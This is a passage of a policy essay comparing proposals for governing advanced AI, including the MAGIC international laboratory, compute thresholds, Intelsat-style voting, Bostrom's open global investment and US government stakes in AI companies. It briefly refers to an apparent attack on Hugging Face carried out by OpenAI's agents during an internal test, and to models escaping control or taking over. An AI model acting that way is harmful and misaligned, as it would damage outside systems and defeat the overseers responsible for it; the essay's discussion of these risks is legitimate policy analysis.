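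Conner returned to the subject in October in the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026), he asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to any country considering joining a partnership like Belfield's. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

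Officials sometimes need to act quickly. If a model can help thousands of people break into hospitals, the government cannot spend a year writing regulations first. Conner accepts this and says another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos too. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models after an independent assessment, with protection against favouritism.

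Groups besides the president's opponents also objected. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said the Anthropic order failed to follow the rule of law. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, the opposite of what the commission wanted in 2024.

### Should the government take over the companies?

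The journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks the government should go much further. In a Zeteo column of 30 October, republished with a new introduction as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls on the American left to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and ownership of it as a question of sovereignty. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who still works on AI despite putting the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

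If companies really are taking a one-in-ten risk with everyone's lives, it is hard to see why their shareholders should decide whether to continue. Ackerman's complaint is stronger than his plan to use the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to make companies accept paid government contracts. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Even a lawful seizure would put the most powerful models under the control of the officials who wrote the June letter. Nationalisation could also make AI companies fully part of the security state, and Ackerman is himself alarmed that they are moving in that direction.

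On 8 June 2026, four days before the letter to Anthropic, the R Street Institute published Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Thierer opposes every form of government ownership of AI companies, from taking shares to outright nationalisation. He thinks people discover through competition which technologies and businesses work. If the government owned the companies, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and they would gain dangerous influence over speech.

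The government's treatment of Anthropic, a company it did not even own, supports his fear of political favouritism. His case for competition applies less well to runaway AI. Markets expose mistakes when products fail, which works if people can recover and try something else. If one company lost control of a superintelligence, people might not be able to recover, and its competitors' caution would not help.

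Thierer wants some rules for companies, and he prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. These would have been much better than private letters to one company at a time. Conner wants more regulation than Thierer does, but both of their approaches would require Congress to pass a law.

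## One international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI

A US government project, or a licensing system run from Washington, would leave other countries with little say over the most powerful AI. In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. A moratorium, or agreed halt, would apply to advanced AI development everywhere else. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a similar monopoly over atomic explosives.

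Many plans for international control rely on testing a model once its developer has built it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a model can improve rapidly during training. They want people to monitor training and abort it if dangerous abilities appear, and they conclude that all such work must happen in one place. That doesn't quite follow, since inspectors could monitor training at several companies. Their stronger argument is that safe designs will probably cost more or perform worse, so companies that use them will lose customers to companies that don't. A laboratory with no rivals could work slowly without losing customers.

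### How MAGIC would work

The laboratory would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and its designers admit to problems with each of these.

To give the laboratory a monopoly, member states would order cloud companies, which rent computers to most AI developers, to block any training run above a set size. These companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would check on one another, keep a directory of AI chips, and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In 2023 one specialist estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. The admitted weakness is that the plan depends on the amount of computing remaining a good guide to what a model can do.

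MAGIC would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little experimental evidence for safer designs. They also warn that if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model and the method leaked, someone could use it to make the largest models elsewhere far more powerful.

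For security, the laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for revealing secrets, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. The proposal mentions Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb. One closed laboratory would also probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but it would be harder to guard.

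MAGIC would be collective in that any country could join and share the benefits. Its first products would be scientific, such as new medicines designed with narrow AI, and sharing the results would cost almost nothing. If its systems proved safe enough, it could move on to general AI and divide the profits. But every extra country with access to the research makes a leak more likely. The proposed compromise is to let many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up their own AI development without being able to see the laboratory's most advanced work.

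### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More calculations usually produce a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the number before training, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous the model will be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, whereas counting calculations doesn't require anyone to foresee how a model might fail.

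Governments have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. Under MAGIC, training runs above a lower threshold would require reports, audits and close national supervision, and the law would forbid runs above a higher one by default. Hausenloy and colleagues give only one figure, 10^24 FLOP, as the size at which cloud companies should block a run.

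MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP was strict even when it was proposed. Epoch AI estimates that Llama-3 70B, which Meta released about six months later, used just under 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the limit. On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is 940 times the limit. The true record may be higher, because many of the newest leading models have no published figure. The estimate for Astra could also be far off. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* says that its least certain figures could be out by a factor of 31 either way. Even if the Astra estimate were too high by that much, the model would have used about 30 times MAGIC's limit.

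An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and in practice training might use 40% of that. At that rate, 80 chips would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a year. The largest known data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* rates as equal to 1.5 million H100s, would reach it in about half an hour.

Belfield defends thresholds partly because they burden very few companies, since only a handful can afford the largest runs and they do one or two a year. This is a good argument for a limit near today's largest runs, but not for one at 10^24 FLOP, which a university or a medium-sized business could reach. A government adopting MAGIC's figure now would have to police far more people than the figure was meant to cover, and would outlaw the way companies make products that people already use every day.

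### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years people can stay within a fixed limit on computing and still build systems that would originally have required k^t times that limit.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that k is around 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. He says his answer might change from day to day. The table applies his estimates to a limit of 10^24 FLOP starting in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

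| k | What the limit is worth after one year | After two years | Time until a run within the limit could match Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | About 10 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^26 | About 3 years |
| 50 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | About 21 months |

If Ho's best guess is right, someone could lawfully train a model as capable as Astra by late 2029, even under a limit that Astra exceeded by a factor of 940.

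The proposed remedy is to lower the limit over time. To keep it equally effective, MAGIC would have to divide it by k every year. If k is 10, the number of chips needed to exceed the limit within a year would fall from 80 to eight after one year, and after two years a single chip could exceed it in under ten months. Each cut would also outlaw some training that was legal the year before. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that controlling AI by limiting computing power would probably become infeasible if progress continued unchecked, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

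The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because researchers measured k while developers were using far more computing every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains may come from a few inventions that help large runs much more than small ones. People confined to small runs would then benefit less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need computing to test new methods, so a cap might slow the discovery of methods that would weaken the cap. Both effects would help MAGIC, though nobody has measured either under a real cap. MAGIC would still run large experiments, and any of its methods that leaked would raise k for everyone else.

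Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run by adapting an existing model, training a small one on a larger one's answers, or letting a finished model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds and found none that regulates the computing used to run a model. Barnett points out that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Governments would also struggle to prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. In 2023 MAGIC might have prevented such models from existing outside the laboratory, but a laboratory founded today would have to deal with the powerful models that companies already have.

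A law can let officials change the limit quickly, as the EU's does, but they would still disagree about how far to cut it because estimates of k differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, well below Ho's best guess. After three years, a k of 3 would call for a limit 27 times lower and a k of 10 for one 1,000 times lower, so whoever chose between them would be deciding what the rest of the world could build.

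### Who would run MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would decide when a design counted as proven safe, when to move on to general AI, or how to divide the profits. They give no voting rule, no method for appointing a director and no way to remove the leadership. A country asked to close its own AI industry would surely want to know whether other countries could outvote it on those decisions.

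The MAGIC proposal is clearer about the source of authority and how to enforce it. MAGIC's authority would come from a treaty. Member governments would enforce the moratorium against their own companies and use export controls against countries that refused to comply. Export controls might work against a country that needs foreign chips, but they would do much less against the United States or China if either decided to leave. MAGIC would have no means of its own to stop them.

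The proposal also openly sets aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would require. It sketches a route in which the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, impose moratoria at home and later combine them in a treaty. It cites as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals that did much the same job. The substitute for today's general AI would be a provably safe version, which nobody has invented.

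A proposal can reasonably describe an institution before working out how to get governments to agree to it. The missing voting rule is a more serious gap, because that rule determines what kind of institution it is. If each major power had a veto, MAGIC's members might be unable to agree on a lower threshold. If a simple majority could decide everything, the countries with the most AI to give up would have little reason to join.

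### Should anyone be exempt?

About a month after the MAGIC proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing, with an agency to enforce it. Some supporters of a cap thought an exemption for an international laboratory would defeat its purpose. The reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If that is true, an AI that escapes from a well-meaning international laboratory is just as dangerous as one that escapes from a company or an army.

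The critics see a dilemma in where to set the limit. Countries will want to cross it for their own important projects if it is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, but if it is high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, MAGIC should not cross it either. They also think the public would accept a ban on building something if it applied to everyone, but not if a more responsible group were exempt and everyone else had to trust them.

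Supporters can reply that the danger depends on who does the work and how. A training run that is reckless at a company racing its rivals to market might be acceptable in a sealed laboratory that can spend five years on it. MAGIC would also be required to stop if it could not prove its designs safe, so in the critics' worst case it would build nothing. It could also offer countries medicines and eventually a share of the profits, whereas a plain ban would offer them only safety in return for what they give up.

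The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face bears on the first reply. A laboratory with no internet connection would have blocked much of the route that OpenAI's agents took. But people at OpenAI also saw warnings and let the work continue, and disconnecting a laboratory from the internet doesn't prevent that. MAGIC's staff would have no competitors to fear, but member governments would be waiting for the benefits that had persuaded them to join, which would put pressure on whoever had to declare a design safe.

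The supporters' best answer is the order to stop, which works only if people outside the laboratory can enforce it. If proof of safety turned out to be impossible, a MAGIC that kept to its safety requirement would in effect be a ban on advanced AI, alongside an expensive research institute. Miotti himself later moved towards calling for outright prohibition.

### If a government took control of the laboratory

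A monopoly also gives anyone seeking control of advanced AI a single target. The 1946 plan would have spread atomic plants among many countries, but MAGIC would put the world's only advanced AI in one building. Singapore seems unlikely to use it to seek world domination, but could not stop a great power from seizing it for that purpose. An oppressive government might also take control without soldiers, by using votes, threats or appointments to control the governing body. No rival laboratory could resist it, because the treaty would have closed them all.

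MacAskill takes this worry seriously in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), although he tentatively favours an international project. He thinks that, compared with well-regulated private companies, a single project could lead to the concentration and abuse of power, and that bureaucratic incompetence could even help an AI take over. He still wants at least a short monopoly, because developers in a close race could not safely pause, and pausing for even a few months while AI was rapidly improving itself could be enormously valuable.

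His main answer, as in *AGI and World Government*, is to divide control among several governments that would check one another. Here he adds some physical safeguards:

- data centres in several member countries;
- switches that would let the leaders of any founding member shut the data centres down;
- model weights encrypted and split among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

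These measures would be an improvement on one building in Singapore. A government that seized a data centre might get machines that others could switch off and a model it could not read. But MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", and computers have to decrypt a model in some form to run it. A government that kept the chips working and retained the staff could also train a replacement. And a founder that could switch everything off could use that power for blackmail.

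Membership is harder to settle. The MAGIC proposal suggests that the United States and China might lead the laboratory together, which would give an authoritarian government a large say in the world's only advanced AI. MacAskill would start with democracies and encourage China to join later. That lowers the risk that a member government would use the AI to oppress people, but China might well respond by racing to build its own or by attacking the project.

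### A partnership that would compete

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues also call for countries to develop AI together, but their goal is to help "bridge powers". These are countries with substantial AI talent and resources, but too little to keep up with the leaders alone. Their co-author Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has also warned that AI could be catastrophic.

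By their figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Other countries could buy American or Chinese models and become dependent on them, or use less AI and fall behind. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models made the danger of dependence look much less theoretical than when the blueprint came out.

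The partnership would pool computing, data and researchers, and would have a few main sites. Members would share costs and benefits in proportion to their contributions or by another agreed formula. Governments would oversee the partnership, but appointed leaders would run it day to day, because the need for consensus has slowed earlier international projects. The founders would settle the details, including whether to license the models or release them openly, so the blueprint gives little more detail than MAGIC on how members would vote or dismiss a bad director. This gap matters less for the partnership than for a monopoly, because countries could leave the partnership and continue to build AI themselves.

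| | MAGIC | The Oxford Martin blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent runaway AI | Avoid dependence on American and Chinese AI |
| Members | Any country, perhaps led by the United States and China | Bridge powers |
| Development elsewhere | Forbidden above a threshold | Continues |
| Attitude to speed | Slow, with a halt if safety is unproven | Fast enough to reach the leaders |

The partnership proposed in the blueprint would be much easier to start, since it needs no permission from Washington or Beijing, but it might not catch up. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. They were counting on five large European sites with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. One American data centre already has the computing power of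 1.5 million H100s, and the partnership would still depend on American chips. The blueprint also emphasises that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left home long ago and might not want to return.

For runaway AI risk, the larger problem is that the partnership would add another developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to make other developers more careful, because top researchers would prefer to work somewhere responsible and companies would have to compete for them. That could happen, but researchers have been able to choose employers that present themselves as careful for years, and the race has continued.

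The partnership might be more useful as a bargaining chip. MacAskill lists a rival programme of this kind among the threats that could persuade the United States to accept an international project. Its members could offer to close it in return for a share of control. But he imagines them threatening to race faster, cut corners on safety or sell their model's weights to China, and these threats would work only if the United States believed they might carry them out.

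## State shareholding and open investment as ways to share control

Unlike the MAGIC proposal, William MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project includes a voting rule. He adapted it from Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Intelsat's members received votes in proportion to the money they contributed. Nick Bostrom would let people anywhere in the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. In the summer of 2026, President Trump and OpenAI discussed giving the US government stakes in the leading AI companies. All of these plans use ownership to spread the benefits of AI, but shares do not always give their owners much control.

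### How Intelsat tied votes to investment

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a network alone. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), it wanted partners because the Kennedy administration was losing the space race, wanted a quick success, and hoped to win over developing countries. The administration also expected that AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, would otherwise build a system mainly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

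Their treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave each member a share of the system equal to its share of the costs, and the same share of the votes on the governing committee. The negotiators set the shares by estimating how much each country would use the satellites, based on its international telephone traffic. They also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. The United States started with 61% of the votes, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Fifteen smaller members shared the rest, down to Vatican City with 0.05%.

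The committee reached most of its decisions unanimously. When it could not, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so the United States, which at first held 61 of the 100 votes, could win alone. The treaty also listed fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. These required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 at first. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could not pass these decisions without the United States. The United States, in turn, needed at least some support from Europe, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes. If certain disputes lasted more than 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes, and the support of those three countries was enough.

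New members could hold no more than 17% in total, and existing members would make room for them by giving up votes proportionally. The treaty lists a starting American share of 61%, which could therefore never fall below about 50.6%. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, which would have allowed it to fall below half.

### Why the United States later gave up votes

The other members accepted American dominance partly because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would let the Europeans negotiate better terms later. They got them in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973. No member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. An important decision needed the support of either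 at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes. Even with 40%, the United States could block a decision only if at least three other members joined it.

Under the new treaty, the board appointed a director general and could dismiss that person for cause. The appointment had to be confirmed by an assembly in which each country had one vote. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition period.

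Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its history is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share an important technology and later accept less control over it. But the United States gave up votes as other countries were catching up. If AGI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage might grow instead, leaving the other members in a weaker position when renegotiating. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

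Intelsat's members could also leave on three months' notice. Countries set up domestic and regional satellite systems, the Soviet Union started a rival network, and competition helped bring about Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. An AGI project with a monopoly could not let its members compete like this, so they would depend much more on their votes.

### MacAskill's nine founders

In January 2026 MacAskill set out a tentative design that he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, so that China will be more likely to join. Both could become members later. MacAskill admits that the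 list is unjust to most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept a project in which it had less influence.

He divides the shares as follows:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for countries that are "in good standing";
- 23% for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

To be in good standing, a country outside the project would have to refrain from attacking project members and get permission before training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. That limit is slightly above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Countries that complied would get access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that did not comply.

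Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would receive about 1% of the shares. That is roughly half the average for the eight smaller founders, which include New Zealand.

The project would pay one or more existing companies to build the AI, so it would still depend partly on their staff and boards to notice danger. MacAskill also wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a lead big enough to let the project stop and start safely would justify that. If the lead turned out smaller than he hopes, the project would have sped up AI without gaining time to be careful.

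### Who would win a vote

With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would include what goals to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The nine founders together would have 67%, only a third of a percentage point more than they would need. They could outvote the rest of the world if they all agreed, but a single dissenting founder would probably force the others to look for votes elsewhere.

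The six-founder rule would give the smaller founders more influence than their votes do. The United States would need support from five of them, so its four Five Eyes partners would not be enough. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could block any major decision if they all opposed it.

These figures hold only if every share carries a vote, but companies and individuals could buy only non-voting shares. Companies might well buy most of the 23%, because MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 23% of that would be $230 billion, far more than most governments could spare. MacAskill also doesn't make clear whether countries in good standing could vote. He reserves shares for them but lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members.

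| Who has votes | Total shares with votes | US share of votes | Nine founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with governments buying all of the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| As above, but countries in good standing cannot vote | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Founders and countries in good standing, with companies buying all of the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

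In the last two cases the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the six-founder rule would restrain it. It would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 22 of the 23 percentage points, or 12 if countries in good standing could not vote. It might start above two-thirds, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and nobody could vote with unsold shares.

The draft treaty that Forethought published with the design leaves out the six-founder rule. A major decision would need only two-thirds of the "vote share". The draft does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If they did, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points from the 25 that other countries held. But "vote share" more naturally means a share of the votes that members can cast. On that reading, the United States would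 have 67.5% and could make every major decision alone, including removing a country from good standing or rewriting the treaty.

The omission is probably a mistake, because MacAskill includes the rule in his main proposal and expects many of his details to be wrong. Either way, a rule like Intelsat's, which required a fixed margin beyond the largest member's own votes, would be more reliable because the United States would need allies no matter how many shares went to companies.

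The draft's list of major decisions also omits changes to the 10^27 limit, so the United States could apparently decide alone how large a model other countries could train. The list does not include pausing a training run either. A policy on the safety measures the project needs as its models become more capable would require two-thirds of the votes, and that policy might cover pauses. If it did not, the United States could decide alone whether to continue training a model that showed signs of escaping control.

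### Switches and split weights

A government could ignore the votes if it seized the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill's kill switches and split model weights would guard against this. A method called secret sharing could split the key to the weights into nine parts, so that any six would unlock a model but five would reveal nothing about the key. Each founder would hold one part, so the United States would have no more power over the key than New Zealand.

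One founder could stop the project, but unlocking a model would take six. This makes sense for runaway AI because an unnecessary halt wastes time, while one that comes too late might be useless.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. That would make a seizure less rewarding, but a government that controlled half the data centres might still have enough chips to carry on. The draft treaty does not mention switches or split weights, although they are the main protection against a member that breaks its promises. These measures would also do little for countries outside the project, which would face a consortium harder to restrain than any single government.

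### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), Bostrom proposes what he thinks is a better arrangement, in which companies build AGI under government rules and people and governments everywhere are free to buy their shares. He thinks a rough version of this already exists. There could be one leading company or several. A company's home government could still block a dangerous product or stop development, but would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

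In his example of a single American company, foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The company would put some of its data centres abroad to make it harder for the US government to seize everything. Several countries could also hold keys to the American data centres, which would shut down if too many of those countries withdrew consent.

Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful investors would defend the company because they owned part of it. A rival government that expected to share the profits might be less desperate to win the race or sabotage the leader. He claims only a modest effect, since China would probably continue its own AI projects even if it owned shares in American companies.

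He also argues that shareholding would be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership. It would be 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned.

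This comparison works better for money than for power. Bostrom suggests that a company could issue shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each and give its founders some of the shares with the most votes. If a few founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Even if the remaining votes were spread like today's share ownership, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.99, higher than for the American project. Bostrom would ideally like votes to be widely distributed too, but founders who already control their companies have little reason to agree.

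### How Bostrom compares it with its rivals

Bostrom compares open investment with a Manhattan Project, with Intelsat, and with CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments run together.

| Model | Who would own the AI | Advantages Bostrom sees | Problems Bostrom sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Direct government control | Excludes other countries and concentrates power |
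| CERN | Many governments | Fairer, and perhaps more acceptable to great powers | Slow to set up and hard to keep secret |
| Intelsat | Governments, according to investment | May seem more legitimate, and other countries' profits could escape US tax | Needs a treaty and a lot of public money |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Uses existing company law and private money | Gives poor people little influence |

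Bostrom's best argument for open investment is that it could start immediately, while an international project might need years of negotiation. In a later version of the paper, he adds that American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. He gives the example of Britain, which was promised full cooperation on atomic energy during the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

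However, compensation would not give investors back their say over AGI. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the United States had illegally taken the Black Hills from the Sioux a century earlier, and awarded them about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land. A country that invested in an American AGI company to protect its independence might also reject money as a substitute for its say over AGI.

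Foreign investors could also keep their shares but lose access to the technology. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it did not take away anyone's investment, so a foreign shareholder could have kept profiting from models it was not allowed to use.

Some readers objected to who would gain most from Bostrom's plan. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid contributing to the risk of extinction, and thought the plan would make enormous fortunes for founders and early investors seem legitimate. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, for instance with an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion. He would not support a tax close to 100%, because it would amount to confiscation.

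### Would shareholders prevent runaway AI?

Another reader pointed out that the paper did not deal with an AGI that tries to take over the world by itself. Bostrom agreed that his model "doesn't particularly address" this, and said the same problem arises under every model. But he argued that under his, both the company and the government would have to approve a dangerous project, so either could refuse, whereas a government running its own Manhattan Project would need only its own approval.

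Two vetoes would help most if the company and the government made independent errors. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, both would approve it 4% of the time. But if officials relied entirely on the company's own tests, the chance would be close to 20%.

More shareholders would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, because investors usually learn about such tests even later than officials do.

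Investors might have a stronger effect on the race between companies, but they could either slow it or speed it up. A fund with shares in every leading AI company would gain little when one beat another and would lose badly if any of them caused a catastrophe, so it might support a joint pause. But shareholders also want returns, and those who own only one company have reason to fear that its competitors will overtake it. Bostrom would allow a single company with a protected lead if competition proved too dangerous. He takes no position on whether one company or several would be better, so shareholding alone does not determine whether a company could stop without being overtaken.

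### Government stakes in American AI companies

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested the idea to the administration in early 2025, and OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. Under the arrangement discussed in June, OpenAI would donate shares to the government to start the fund, so taxpayers would not have to buy them.

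Trump presented government stakes in AI companies as a way for the public to share in the profits, and said they would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50%. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not in talks about giving up any shares.

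The government was also taking stakes in companies outside AI. A July podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), discussed OpenAI as part of the government's rapidly growing collection of stakes in private companies.

Supporters argued that public research and government policy had helped create the AI companies, so the public should share in their success. Some also thought a stake would give officials more influence over how companies used their most powerful models. Opponents worried that the government would favour the companies it held shares in, both over smaller competitors and when it wrote safety rules. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want the government as an investor to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

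### Control or only income?

A 5% stake in ordinary shares would give the government very little control. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI but cannot choose its directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them. At Anthropic, a government with 5% of the ordinary voting shares would have about 2.5% of the general shareholder vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. The founders could outvote the government even if it owned all the ordinary voting shares. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would bring in much more income, but it would not give the government control of Anthropic unless the company's share structure changed.

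The government does not need shares to control a company. It owned no shares in Anthropic in June, yet a single letter from it was enough to take two models offline. It could also use contracts, regulation or the Defense Production Act. A few per cent of the vote would add almost nothing to these powers.

The shares could still affect how officials used the powers they already had. If an AI company were worth $1 trillion and a safety order halved its value, a government with a 5% stake would lose $25 billion. That is small next to the federal budget, and the government already has a larger interest in AI profits through corporation tax. Political pressure might matter more, because if millions of people received money from a fund whose value depended on AI, a president who ordered a long pause would cut their payments. With a 50% stake, the safety order would cost the government $250 billion,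 and the pressure would be much greater.

A government stake in the company would also weaken Bostrom's second veto. He values the government's approval because it comes from outside the company, but a government that profits from the company shares some of its reasons for continuing. The fund's managers could reduce the problem by staying independent of the regulators, but that would not stop elected officials from caring about the payments.

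A government can also have control of a company without much income from it. Bostrom mentions the "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions, and calls it a form of soft nationalisation when a government holds it. A golden share that could block a dangerous training run would be far more useful for preventing runaway AI than a donated 5%, even if it paid no dividend. But it would give the veto to the same government that sent Anthropic the June letter, and shareholders do not normally have to explain their votes in public.

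## A ban on superintelligence and a body to enforce it

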